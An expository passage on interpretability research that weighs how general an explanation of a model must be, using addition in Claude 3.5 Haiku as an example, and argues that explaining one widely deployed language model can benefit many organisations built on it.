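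Generality is the difference between explaining systems and developing theory that holds up best, but it is a matter of degree. Someone might want to explain a single answer of 95, all of Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-digit sums, addition in language models, or how neural networks learn any task. Each wider claim needs wider evidence. The graph for one prompt can't establish how a model adds in general, and even 10,000 sums in one model can't establish how another model adds. A general account also doesn't settle a particular case. Even a perfect theory of how language models learn would not show the bank that its assistant had read last year's policy.

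Explaining a particular model can be more useful when it is a large language model. A credit-scoring model usually serves one lender, so an explanation of its faults helps that lender and its customers. Thousands of organisations may build on the same language model, and a fault in it can appear in all their systems. Finding the cause of such a fault can therefore help far more people, even if the developer's next model doesn't share it.
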